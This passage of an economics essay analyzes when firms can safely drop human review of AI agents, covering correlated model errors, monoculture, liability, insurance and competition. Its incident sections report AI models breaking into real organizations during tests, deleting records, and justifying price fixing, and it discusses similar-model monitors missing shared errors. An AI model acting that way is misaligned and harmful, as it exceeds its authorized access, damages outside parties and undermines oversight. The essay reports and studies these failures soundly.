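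Competition had made the funds more fragile. The same strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and funds borrowed more to keep their profits up. In 1998, when another large hedge fund nearly collapsed, the simulated strategy had shown little sign of trouble.

In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades and concluded that the selling had begun in July. They also found signs that firms that normally buy when others sell started pulling back on August 8. They call their explanation tentative because the funds' holdings were secret, but it fits the sudden rebound, which would be hard to explain if the models had simply stopped working.

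A rule that protects one firm can therefore hurt a group of firms that all follow it. The risk is greatest when the rule forces an action, such as a sale. If a hundred retailers' agents all cut prices when weekly sales fall, one slow week could start a price war that no retailer wanted. A rule that only pauses an agent doesn't add to the pressure in this way, although it may leave work undone.

### Systems that react to each other

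The flash crash of May 6, 2010, lasted about 36 minutes. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, published a joint report on it. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's account at length.

At 2:32 p.m., when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value follows the S&P 500. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

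This trading raised the volume without bringing in many new buyers. Suppose volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 80,000. An algorithm set to sell 9% of volume would go from selling 900 a minute to selling 7,200. Actual volume during the crash was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day.

The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. The exchange's system then automatically paused trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades took place at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 p.m. prices.

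People still disagree about what caused the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-speed traders did not start it but made it worse by buying or selling just ahead of slower traders. In 2016 the CFTC announced a court order finding that Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain, had contributed to the imbalance between buy and sell orders. Sarao had pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) studied the day's trading by the millisecond in *The Flash Crash* and considered it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash (reported in Fortune, 2016). CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades and has an obvious interest in defending it, maintains that its market stayed orderly while the stock markets were in crisis.

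The dispute is mainly about what started the fall. None of these accounts depends on a programming fault like Knight's. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit" and that the disruption spread between linked markets within minutes. Testing each program separately would probably not have revealed the danger.

Agents that deal with other firms' agents could create similar loops. A manufacturer's purchasing agent might order extra parts whenever delivery times lengthen, while its suppliers' agents quote longer delivery times whenever orders rise. Each response is sensible on its own, but together they could leave the manufacturer with a large stock of parts it doesn't need.

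### Different language models, similar mistakes

Running a firm's agents on several models instead of one helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two large sets of multiple-choice answers by counting how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the software company Writer, with no publicly stated connection between them, gave the same wrong answer more than 99%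 of the time when both were wrong.

Random guessing is a low baseline for judging the agreement, because some wrong answers would tempt people too. Such answers could explain some of the agreement, but that does not make two models any safer as checks on each other.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their score is 0.5. For two equally accurate models, the score equals ρ in the variance formula. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability a model gives each answer.

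Researchers compared the mistakes of 130 models with those of similarly accurate models from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers also had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

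The similarity scores in that study come from multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues say they have not shown that similarity causes the judges' bias. Both studies used models that are now old. Accuracy and similarity rose together, so there is little reason to expect newer models to be more independent. A firm would still need to test the ones it uses.

### What shared errors do to machine review

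Suppose an agent gets 10% of cases wrong, and a second model would get the same share wrong if it did the work itself. If the second model catches an error whenever it gets the case right, the share of errors it catches is

(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

| Correlation between the two models' errors | Share of errors caught | Errors missed in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 72% | 280 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 550 |
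| 0.8 | 18% | 820 |

The second model is 90% accurate in every row, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the difference. The firm has to measure how often the reviewer catches the agent's own mistakes, as Ghanem recommends. The calculation is pessimistic where checking is easier than doing the work. It is also pessimistic where the two models give different wrong answers, because their disagreement is a warning.

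Machine review may still be better than the human review it replaces. In the test of coding approvals described earlier, people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, fewer than in even the last row of the table. But a tired person probably misses errors somewhat at random, while a model with a blind spot may miss nearly every case of one kind. An attacker who finds that blind spot can exploit it repeatedly.

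### When many firms rely on the same model

Monoculture, a term from farming, describes many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Kim and colleagues simulated it in hiring by having models rank real résumés for firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms each chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used one model for the same job, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% still got none. That 20% may include correct rejections of unsuitable applicants as well as shared errors.

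Even without a sudden failure, monoculture can lower the quality of decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyzes firms that hire from the same pool and can use either a shared algorithm or their own evaluators. The algorithm may be more accurate for any single firm, so each firm chooses it. But the firms can make worse hires overall than they would with separate evaluators, because reusing the same ranking loses the information that a second independent opinion would add. This is the same problem as in the earlier game with two firms.

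*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a newer analysis, is more reassuring. It calculates how far total welfare can fall below the best possible level when participants in a hiring market follow their own interests. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets that fit its model, but leaves open whether this holds in other models. Both papers study how good hiring decisions are overall, whereas a firm worried about one enormous loss needs to know how bad the worst outcome could be.

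### Remedies that work for agents

People also make correlated errors. Claims adjusters who follow the same faulty manual will make the same error, and the managers of the 2007 funds presumably approved the rules that made the funds all sell. Keeping human reviewers therefore doesn't guarantee independent judgment. Still, people may vary more than models. Kim and colleagues cite research in which models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

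The bigger difference is speed, because a sale that takes hours gives people time to notice a problem and stop. The company whose algorithm sold in the flash crash had made a sale of the same size before, partly by hand. That sale took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

Limits on total spending carry over well to AI agents that spend money. Software can add up refunds and stop at $40,000 a week without checking whether any of them was correct. The limit must stop the work automatically, which Knight's did not, and it must cover all the agents together. A limit is less useful for an agent that makes promises, because the cost of a promise may be unknown.

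Halts may suit agents better than they suit trading, because most customers can wait an hour for a refund, while trading firms lose opportunities during a halt. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses in trading followed by an orderly reopening, so that buyers and sellers can return together. The recovery after the five-second pause supports this, though one event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery. Knowing when to halt is harder. A sudden jump in refunds is easy to see, but an agent that rejects valid claims might make the firm's accounts look better than usual.

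Staged release would reduce the loss from the rare large fault in the earlier example, in which about 10% of a million decisions go wrong and cost $10.1 million. If only 1% of the decisions used the new version, the loss from those decisions would be about $100,000. Knight had also installed its code in stages, but this did not expose the fault because the orders that triggered it did not arrive until August 1. A staged release has to include real work of every important kind. The firm should also practice going back to the old version, since Knight's attempt to do so made things worse.

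Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In the review example, the reviewer's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the agent's, and the reviewer catches 45% of the agent's errors. An equally accurate reviewer with a correlation of 0.2 would catch 72%. A different kind of check may help more. For example, ordinary software that compares an invoice with the contract price won't repeat a language model's misreading of a customer's email.

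Supply contracts remain the hardest case. Suppose an agent misunderstands one liability clause and repeats the mistake in all 300 contracts a firm signs each year. If each mistake costs $50,000 and the first dispute comes after two years, the firm will have signed 600 bad contracts, for a total loss of $30 million. Before that dispute, a cap on the size of each contract wouldn't reveal the problem, nothing would trigger a halt, and a month-long staged release would look like a success.

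A repeated mistake is also easier to find by sampling than scattered ones. If the clause is wrong in every contract, a lawyer who recognizes the problem needs to read only one. If it is wrong in a tenth of them, reading 30 chosen at random gives a 96% chance of including at least one with the error. At $200 each, that costs $6,000, compared with $60,000 to review all 300. The sample would miss most one-off errors, so it could not replace full review of contracts this valuable, but it would protect the firm from a shared mistake, provided the lawyer read the sample before the firm signed the rest.

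## Losses that are bounded for the firm but not for society

A firm can lose only what it has. If the firm that signed 600 bad contracts had only $5 million, it would go bankrupt before paying the full $30 million. The companies it owed would bear the unpaid part, which makes it an external loss.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes what happens when people who cause accidents can't pay for them. A party is judgment-proof if it can't fully pay the damages it legally owes. The term applies to a firm whose liability exceeds its assets and insurance combined, as well as to penniless individuals.

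A loss can also be external because the people harmed never claim. Let L be the total harm, s the share of it for which people claim successfully, A the firm's assets and I its insurance. The victims can then collect the smaller of two amounts:

min(s × L, A + I).

Everything above that is external, so the firm has no financial reason to count it.

### The review rule when the firm cannot pay

Suppose an engineering firm with $20 million in assets and no insurance uses an agent to approve software changes at chemical plants. In one case in 10,000, the agent approves a change that would cause a $1 billion accident. A reviewer would catch half of these errors, at a cost of $2,000 per change. Review is worth its cost when r × p × L exceeds that cost, so the answer depends on whether L is the firm's loss, which is limited to its $20 million in assets, or society's loss of $1 billion.

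| | Firm | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an error (L) | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Worth of review (r × p × L) | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of review | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Error rate at which review breaks even | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 250,000 |

The firm gains $1,000 per change by dropping review, while society as a whole loses $48,000. If the accident cost $10 billion instead, the firm's calculation would stay the same, because it can't lose more than $20 million. Review would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $40 million in assets.

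This differs from an ordinary misjudgment of risk. Zillow paid too much for homes because its forecasts were wrong, and better forecasts would have saved it money. The engineering firm may know the error rate and the size of the accident exactly and still profit from dropping review, so better data would not give it a financial reason to keep review.

The decision can even meet the bounded-loss condition. Suppose the engineering firm is a subsidiary of a group worth $5 billion. Courts normally limit a parent company's loss to what it invested in the subsidiary, so the group can lose at most $20 million, an amount it knows in advance and can afford. The condition therefore helps predict what firms will automate, but it is a poor guide to what they should automate unless it includes everyone's losses.

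Some companies have a legal duty to consider more than their own losses. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, says that as a public benefit corporation it must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects. But under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce that duty, so the duty gives injured outsiders no extra claim.

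### Small harms that nobody claims for

A firm with plenty of money can ignore harm too, if the harm is thinly spread. Suppose a large electricity company uses an agent to book repair visits. The agent gets one booking in ten wrong, and each error wastes half a day of a customer's time, worth $80. A reviewer would catch half the errors for $2 per booking. Review is worth an average of $4 per booking to society, but if only one affected customer in twenty claims compensation, review saves the company only 20 cents per booking.

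In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate injurers who can't pay from injurers who don't get caught. Earlier writers had often treated these as one problem, but they need different remedies. Compulsory insurance wouldn't help electricity customers who never claim. Multiplying each award by 20, to $1,600, would give the electricity company a reason to keep review, but would have no effect on the engineering firm, which can't pay even the basic damages.

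Some errors make the firm money. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5, which had earlier called price fixing unethical, justified doing it in a business test. If an agent fixed prices at a real company, each customer would pay slightly more without knowing why, and the company would see only higher profits. An organization that gains from its errors may have little reason to correct them, as in Robodebt.

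### When tests reached real companies

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the systems of real outside organizations. The tests were supposed to involve only fictional targets, but the test environments had internet access by mistake. The same contractor, Irregular, ran the tests for all three developers, so the incidents are also an example of failures with a shared cause.

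Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, described break-ins at three organizations, the earliest in April. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach before publication had not noticed the break-ins. In the most serious case, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and said that a model had deleted records in one of the earlier cases. By then, the company had notified everyone affected. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, but it now found that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

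Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into one company, which it did not name. It attributed the breach to an error by Irregular (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, CNN). Meta promised a full account once it had investigated (Fortune, 2026). Huo called Meta's first statement brief and vague (*Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, NPR, 2026).

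Google confirmed on September 18 that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Google says that it informed the three companies and that the model stopped after identifying them as real. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google also says the incidents caused no damage.

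The developers paid for their own investigations. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests and eventually searched 481 million records of its models' work. The outside organizations, which had not agreed to take part in the tests, had data exposed and records deleted, and presumably had to spend staff time checking and securing their systems. Anthropic said it was helping them repair the damage, but its July report doesn't estimate their costs or mention compensation.

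All three developers could easily pay for harm on this scale, so the incidents aren't examples of the judgment-proof problem. But they show that external losses can go unclaimed, because an organization that hasn't noticed a break-in can't sue over it. Most of what outsiders know about the incidents comes from the companies responsible.

Checking that the internet connection was off before the tests began would probably have been a better way to prevent the incidents than more human review. Anthropic lists this check among the steps that could have prevented them, and it would have cost far less than review. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found six that had caused break-ins. Even at an optimistic $20 per run, having people read them all would have cost about $2.8 million, or $470,000 for each harmful run.

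### Liability and punitive damages

A lawsuit over the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face may clarify who is responsible for such harm. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group accuses the company of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" and wants a court order against further unauthorized access. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

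A California law signed in 2025 stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, but plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

Most accident claims in the United States depend on negligence, so the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm even if it was careful. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for training and deploying advanced AI. Developers would then have a reason to take every worthwhile precaution, including those a court would not think to consider.

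Strict liability works less well when the defendant can't pay. Without review, the engineering firm expects to pay $2,000 per change in damages, which is one ten-thousandth of its $20 million. Review would cost $2,000 and only halve those expected damages, so the firm won't pay for it. Under a negligence rule, if courts accept review as reasonable care, review removes the firm's liability completely. That saves $2,000, the same as review costs, so a slightly richer firm would keep it. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) also finds that the two rules create different incentives when the injurer can't pay in full. Negligence loses its advantage if courts can't tell real review from nominal review.

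Weil would address the judgment-proof problem by charging firms for catastrophes before they happen, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose that for every $1 billion accident there are 100 smaller ones with the same causes, each costing $1 million. The engineering firm could not pay $980 million of the damages for the large accident. If courts added $9.8 million in punitive damages for each small accident, the firm's expected payments would equal the full expected harm.

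Weil's proposal depends on small accidents happening first and having the same causes as large ones. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never occurred. The engineering firm could afford one award of $10.8 million but not two. US courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. The proposal would therefore require changes in the law.

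### Insurance that firms must buy and insurers may not sell

Another remedy is to make firms show in advance that they can pay for harm they cause. California, for example, requires companies that test driverless cars to have $5 million available for damages, through insurance or other means. No such general requirement exists for AI agents.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, and to weaken it when they can't. Suppose the engineering firm had to insure the full $1 billion. The insurer would need to charge at least $100,000 per change without review and $50,000 with it. If the insurer could verify the review, the firm would spend $2,000 on it to save $50,000 in premiums. If it couldn't, it would charge the same price either way, and the firm would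 drop review, with its own $20 million no longer at risk.

LawAI, a research institute, argues that insurers can act as private regulators because they profit when their customers have fewer accidents. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how people drive. An insurer could similarly monitor a firm's use of agents, perhaps by planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

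However, many insurers are now trying to avoid AI risks. In 2025, Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions, professional errors and the management of benefit plans, according to Carrier Management (2026). In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard insurance forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Their definition of generative AI covers any trained system that can create text, images or code (Independent Agent, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*), so it would include most agents.

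Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI damages from general liability policies. Regulators approved more than 80% of these requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insurers may not use the exclusions even when regulators approve them. AIG told a regulator it had no plans to use its own immediately, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property policies may still cover some AI losses. These general liability exclusions are separate from the malpractice limits that affect radiology.

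An exclusion can make a firm more careful about medium-sized losses. If the engineering firm had a $30 million policy, its insurer would pay for a $10 million accident. With AI excluded, the firm would pay for that accident itself and have more reason to keep review. After a $1 billion accident, the firm would lose everything with or without the policy, but with the exclusion victims could collect only $20 million instead of $50 million.

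Insurance may also be unable to cover the largest losses. Anthropic warns in its share filing that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). A law requiring developers to insure against all the losses from a possible catastrophe could therefore amount to a ban.

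### Audits, fines and a draft US law

Outside audits can help uncover harm that nobody has noticed. Anthropic asked METR to investigate three incidents and, while collecting records for METR, found a fourth that its own search had missed. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to records and staff, but that access still depends on the agreement of the company being investigated.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, have voluntarily committed to hiring outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Illinois has passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't start until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Neither measure covers an ordinary firm that stops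 reviewing its agents' work.

Auditors could also publish what they find about harm to people outside the firm. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing says little about risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public.

Fines don't depend on victims coming forward, but the money doesn't go to the victims. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The maximum is €900 million for a company with €30 billion in turnover and €15 million for one with €200 million. The smaller fine would be a weak deterrent if the possible harm were €1 billion.

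It isn't clear that these fines could apply to the test incidents. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts testing as research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month.

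In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would cover harm to organizations like those in the 2026 incidents, but a developer without enough money still could not pay the full damages. As of December 4, the bill was only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

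### When liability blocks safer automation

Heavy liability can also prevent automation that would have reduced harm. Suppose a company sells an agent that checks prescriptions for small clinics. Each year the agent prevents 100 serious injuries and causes five, and each injury costs $1 million. The company makes $3 million a year before damages. If the company has to pay for the five injuries, it loses $2 million a year and shuts down, and society loses a net benefit of $95 million a year.

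The company can't simply charge clinics more, because patients, not clinics, bore most of the losses from the human errors that its machine prevents. Making only the machine's owner pay for injuries therefore favors the human method, which is more dangerous. Shavell (2005) similarly warns that asset and insurance requirements can keep out firms whose work would be worth having. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues that when a business can't insure an activity, it is nearly prohibited from doing it.

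Congress dealt with this problem in 1986 by creating a compensation fund for vaccine injuries, after lawsuits had led several US manufacturers to stop production. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, and injured people can usually claim without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. A similar fund for a medical agent would compensate patients without putting the company out of business, but it would weaken the company's incentive to prevent errors unless the tax rose with the harm the agent had caused.

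The objection is strongest when there is good evidence that the machine causes less harm than the people it replaces, as the crash data suggest for Waymo. It is much weaker for the engineering firm, which could keep using its agent and pay $2,000 for review. If liability led the firm to pay for review, the work would stay automated and the expected harm would fall by half.

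## Evidence on whether competition removes review before the conditions are met

According to the competition view, rivals can force a firm to drop human review even when the firm pays for its own errors and so has a reason to keep it. Good evidence for this would show firms dropping review because a rival had done so, or because they expected one to, in a highly competitive market where errors are costly and take a long time to surface.

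Even without rivals, a firm might cut review because the agent has become so accurate that review is no longer worthwhile, or simply to save money. Either would look much like the effect of competition. Suppose an insurer that settles claims without review enters half of a country's regions, and the local insurers all use the same agent. The share of claims the local insurers review falls from 90% to 60% in the regions it enters and from 90% to 80% elsewhere. If the regions were otherwise alike, better agents and ordinary cost-cutting could explain a 10-point fall in every region, and the new rival would account for the other 20 points or so where it entered. Most current evidence consists of surveys and company announcements, which are much weaker evidence than this kind of comparison.

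### Surveys on unreviewed changes

The technology news site VentureBeat asks its readers and panel members whether their organizations let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone. In August 2026, 140 people answered. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports a sharp move back toward human approval at organizations that deploy autonomous agents.

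| Answer | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Allow unreviewed changes or are building toward them | 75% | 56% |
| The same, among people who make the final purchasing decisions | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human approval | 20% | 42% |

The 56% consists of 32% that already allowed such changes and 24% that were building toward them. The first group allowed only particular low-risk agents or changes, some of which may well meet the five conditions.

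Competition presumably didn't ease between July and August, so the fall doesn't fit a steady move away from review. But the figures are weak evidence, because the respondents chose to take part and the two surveys questioned separate groups. About 118 of August's 140 respondents worked at organizations with autonomous agents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points. In VentureBeat's June survey, which Machine Learning Times describes, about two-thirds allowed unreviewed changes or were building toward them, so the share seems to have risen before it fell.

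Plumb notes that the data don't show why firms became more cautious. OpenAI's July 21 disclosure that its agents had hacked outside companies may have contributed, as may firms' own experience. Among August respondents whose organizations test AI systems before release, 61% said that at least one system had passed those tests in the past year and then failed customers. This figure is a share of firms rather than a failure rate, so a firm with one failure in a hundred releases counts the same as a firm with one failure in two. Still, many firms have seen their automatic checks miss something that customers noticed.

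The earlier surveys fit the competition view better. In June only one respondent in 20 fully trusted automated evaluation, which means many firms were planning to drop review before they trusted its replacement. According to a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, firms whose agents had failed customers trusted the tests less in July but were moving toward autonomy faster. Competition could explain that, but so could heavy use of agents. If each agent has a 10% chance of a visible failure in a year, a firm with ten agents has a 65% chance of seeing at least one. Heavy users would then report both more failures and more autonomy, even if neither caused the other.

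### Klarna and other reversals

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known firm to have brought people back. In early 2024 it launched a customer service chatbot using OpenAI's technology, and it later said the chatbot did the work of 700 people. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in May 2025 that the company had given too much weight to cost and got "lower quality" as a result. He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

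The reversal was small. The new scheme had two freelance agents at that point, and Klarna was still not replacing other employees who left. By November 2025 the chatbot did the work of 853 people and had saved about $60 million (CXM (2025)), or roughly $70,000 per job. In February 2026 Siemiatkowski expected the workforce to fall from 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year (Fortune (2026)). At that rate Klarna would fall below 2,000 in two years if it replaced nobody, so the forecast allows some hiring.

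People still disagree about the chatbot's quality. Klarna says customers are as satisfied with it as with human agents. An analyst quoted by Customer Experience Dive says customers complained of generic answers, and calls Klarna almost "the poster child for bad AI deployment." Both could be right if the chatbot does well on simple questions and badly on the rest.

Klarna doesn't fit the competition view well. Siemiatkowski blamed a focus on cost rather than a rival, and the company changed course, at least a little, when quality suffered. McDonald's is a clearer counterexample, because fast food is very competitive. Ivanova reports that McDonald's ended a three-year trial of AI at its drive-throughs, during which the system gave one customer an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. More recently, IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) reports that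 Ford has recruited experienced engineers while reassessing its automated systems.

Customers notice a bad chatbot or a wrong order at once, though, so firms would correct these errors whether or not the competition view is right. A bad clause in a supply contract can produce no complaints for two years. Reversals in customer service are therefore weak evidence about work with slow feedback, where the competition view is most worrying.

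Sinch, which sells communications software, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers and found that 74% of their organizations had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* puts the rate at 81% among those with the most mature governance. Their rate may be higher because they notice more problems. Exposure of customer data was the most common trigger. But a firm that withdraws an agent hasn't necessarily restored human review, and it may release a better agent a month later.

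### Adoption, profit and fear of falling behind

If unreviewed agents gave firms a decisive advantage, their profits should begin to show it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) show that a quarter of US businesses use AI, but more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In most industries, then, careful firms probably aren't yet losing customers to rivals that run on agents, though careful software firms may be.

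Fear of rivals can influence a firm before it loses any customers to them. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives that Ivanova describes, 64% said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only one AI project in four had delivered its promised return. The survey links competition to hasty investment but not to the removal of review, since a firm can buy an agent too early and still have a person approve everything it does.

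In a mid-2025 survey of 603 business leaders, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or less important work (Fortune, 2025). Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) reports that 61% of leaders expect most agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people in an oversight role. However, 75% also think that people working with agents create more value than automation alone.

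Better evidence that competition weakens review comes from vehicle emissions testing, an older business that didn't use AI. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more local competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Inspectors still did the tests but became more lenient. The parallel with agents is imperfect, because drivers wanted a weak inspection, while a firm reviewing its own contracts wants to find the errors. The parallel is closest when a customer wants quick approval, as with a loan application.

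### AI companies ask for a joint slowdown

People who build AI have given the most direct testimony that competition can keep firms from slowing down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (text in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown now.

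The situation they describe has the same structure as the earlier two-firm game, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same comparison. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a commercial "race to the bottom" and called on companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities.

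The pace of AI development and human review of agents' decisions are separate issues, but they overlap in AI research, where agents now do much of the work. According to Axios, Anthropic said in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. A hidden flaw in a new model could do serious damage and go unnoticed for months, so this work does not fit the five conditions well.

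Companies have nevertheless slowed down somewhat on their own. OpenAI paused some of its model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require a wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The difference between the two waits might roughly measure how much caution competition takes away, or Anthropic may think that 14 days is enough for its current models.

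### Whether the appeals serve the companies

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, disputes that competition leaves the companies no choice. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that, as the frontier developers, they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He thinks they want the government to suspend antitrust law so they can "form a cartel" and to replace product liability with an approval process. He argues that liability and market pressure already discipline them (The Next Web's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026)). In an interview with CBS, he said that safety was the developers' job and that the debate was "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

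Critics of the industry are suspicious too. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that the race to the bottom is real, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to go public.

Some firms can be trapped by competition and still benefit from rules that limit it. If every company had to stop where it is, the leader would keep its lead. Large companies can also bear the cost of new rules more easily than small ones. Large companies had reason to want predictable rules in 2026, because the US government was already intervening case by case. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

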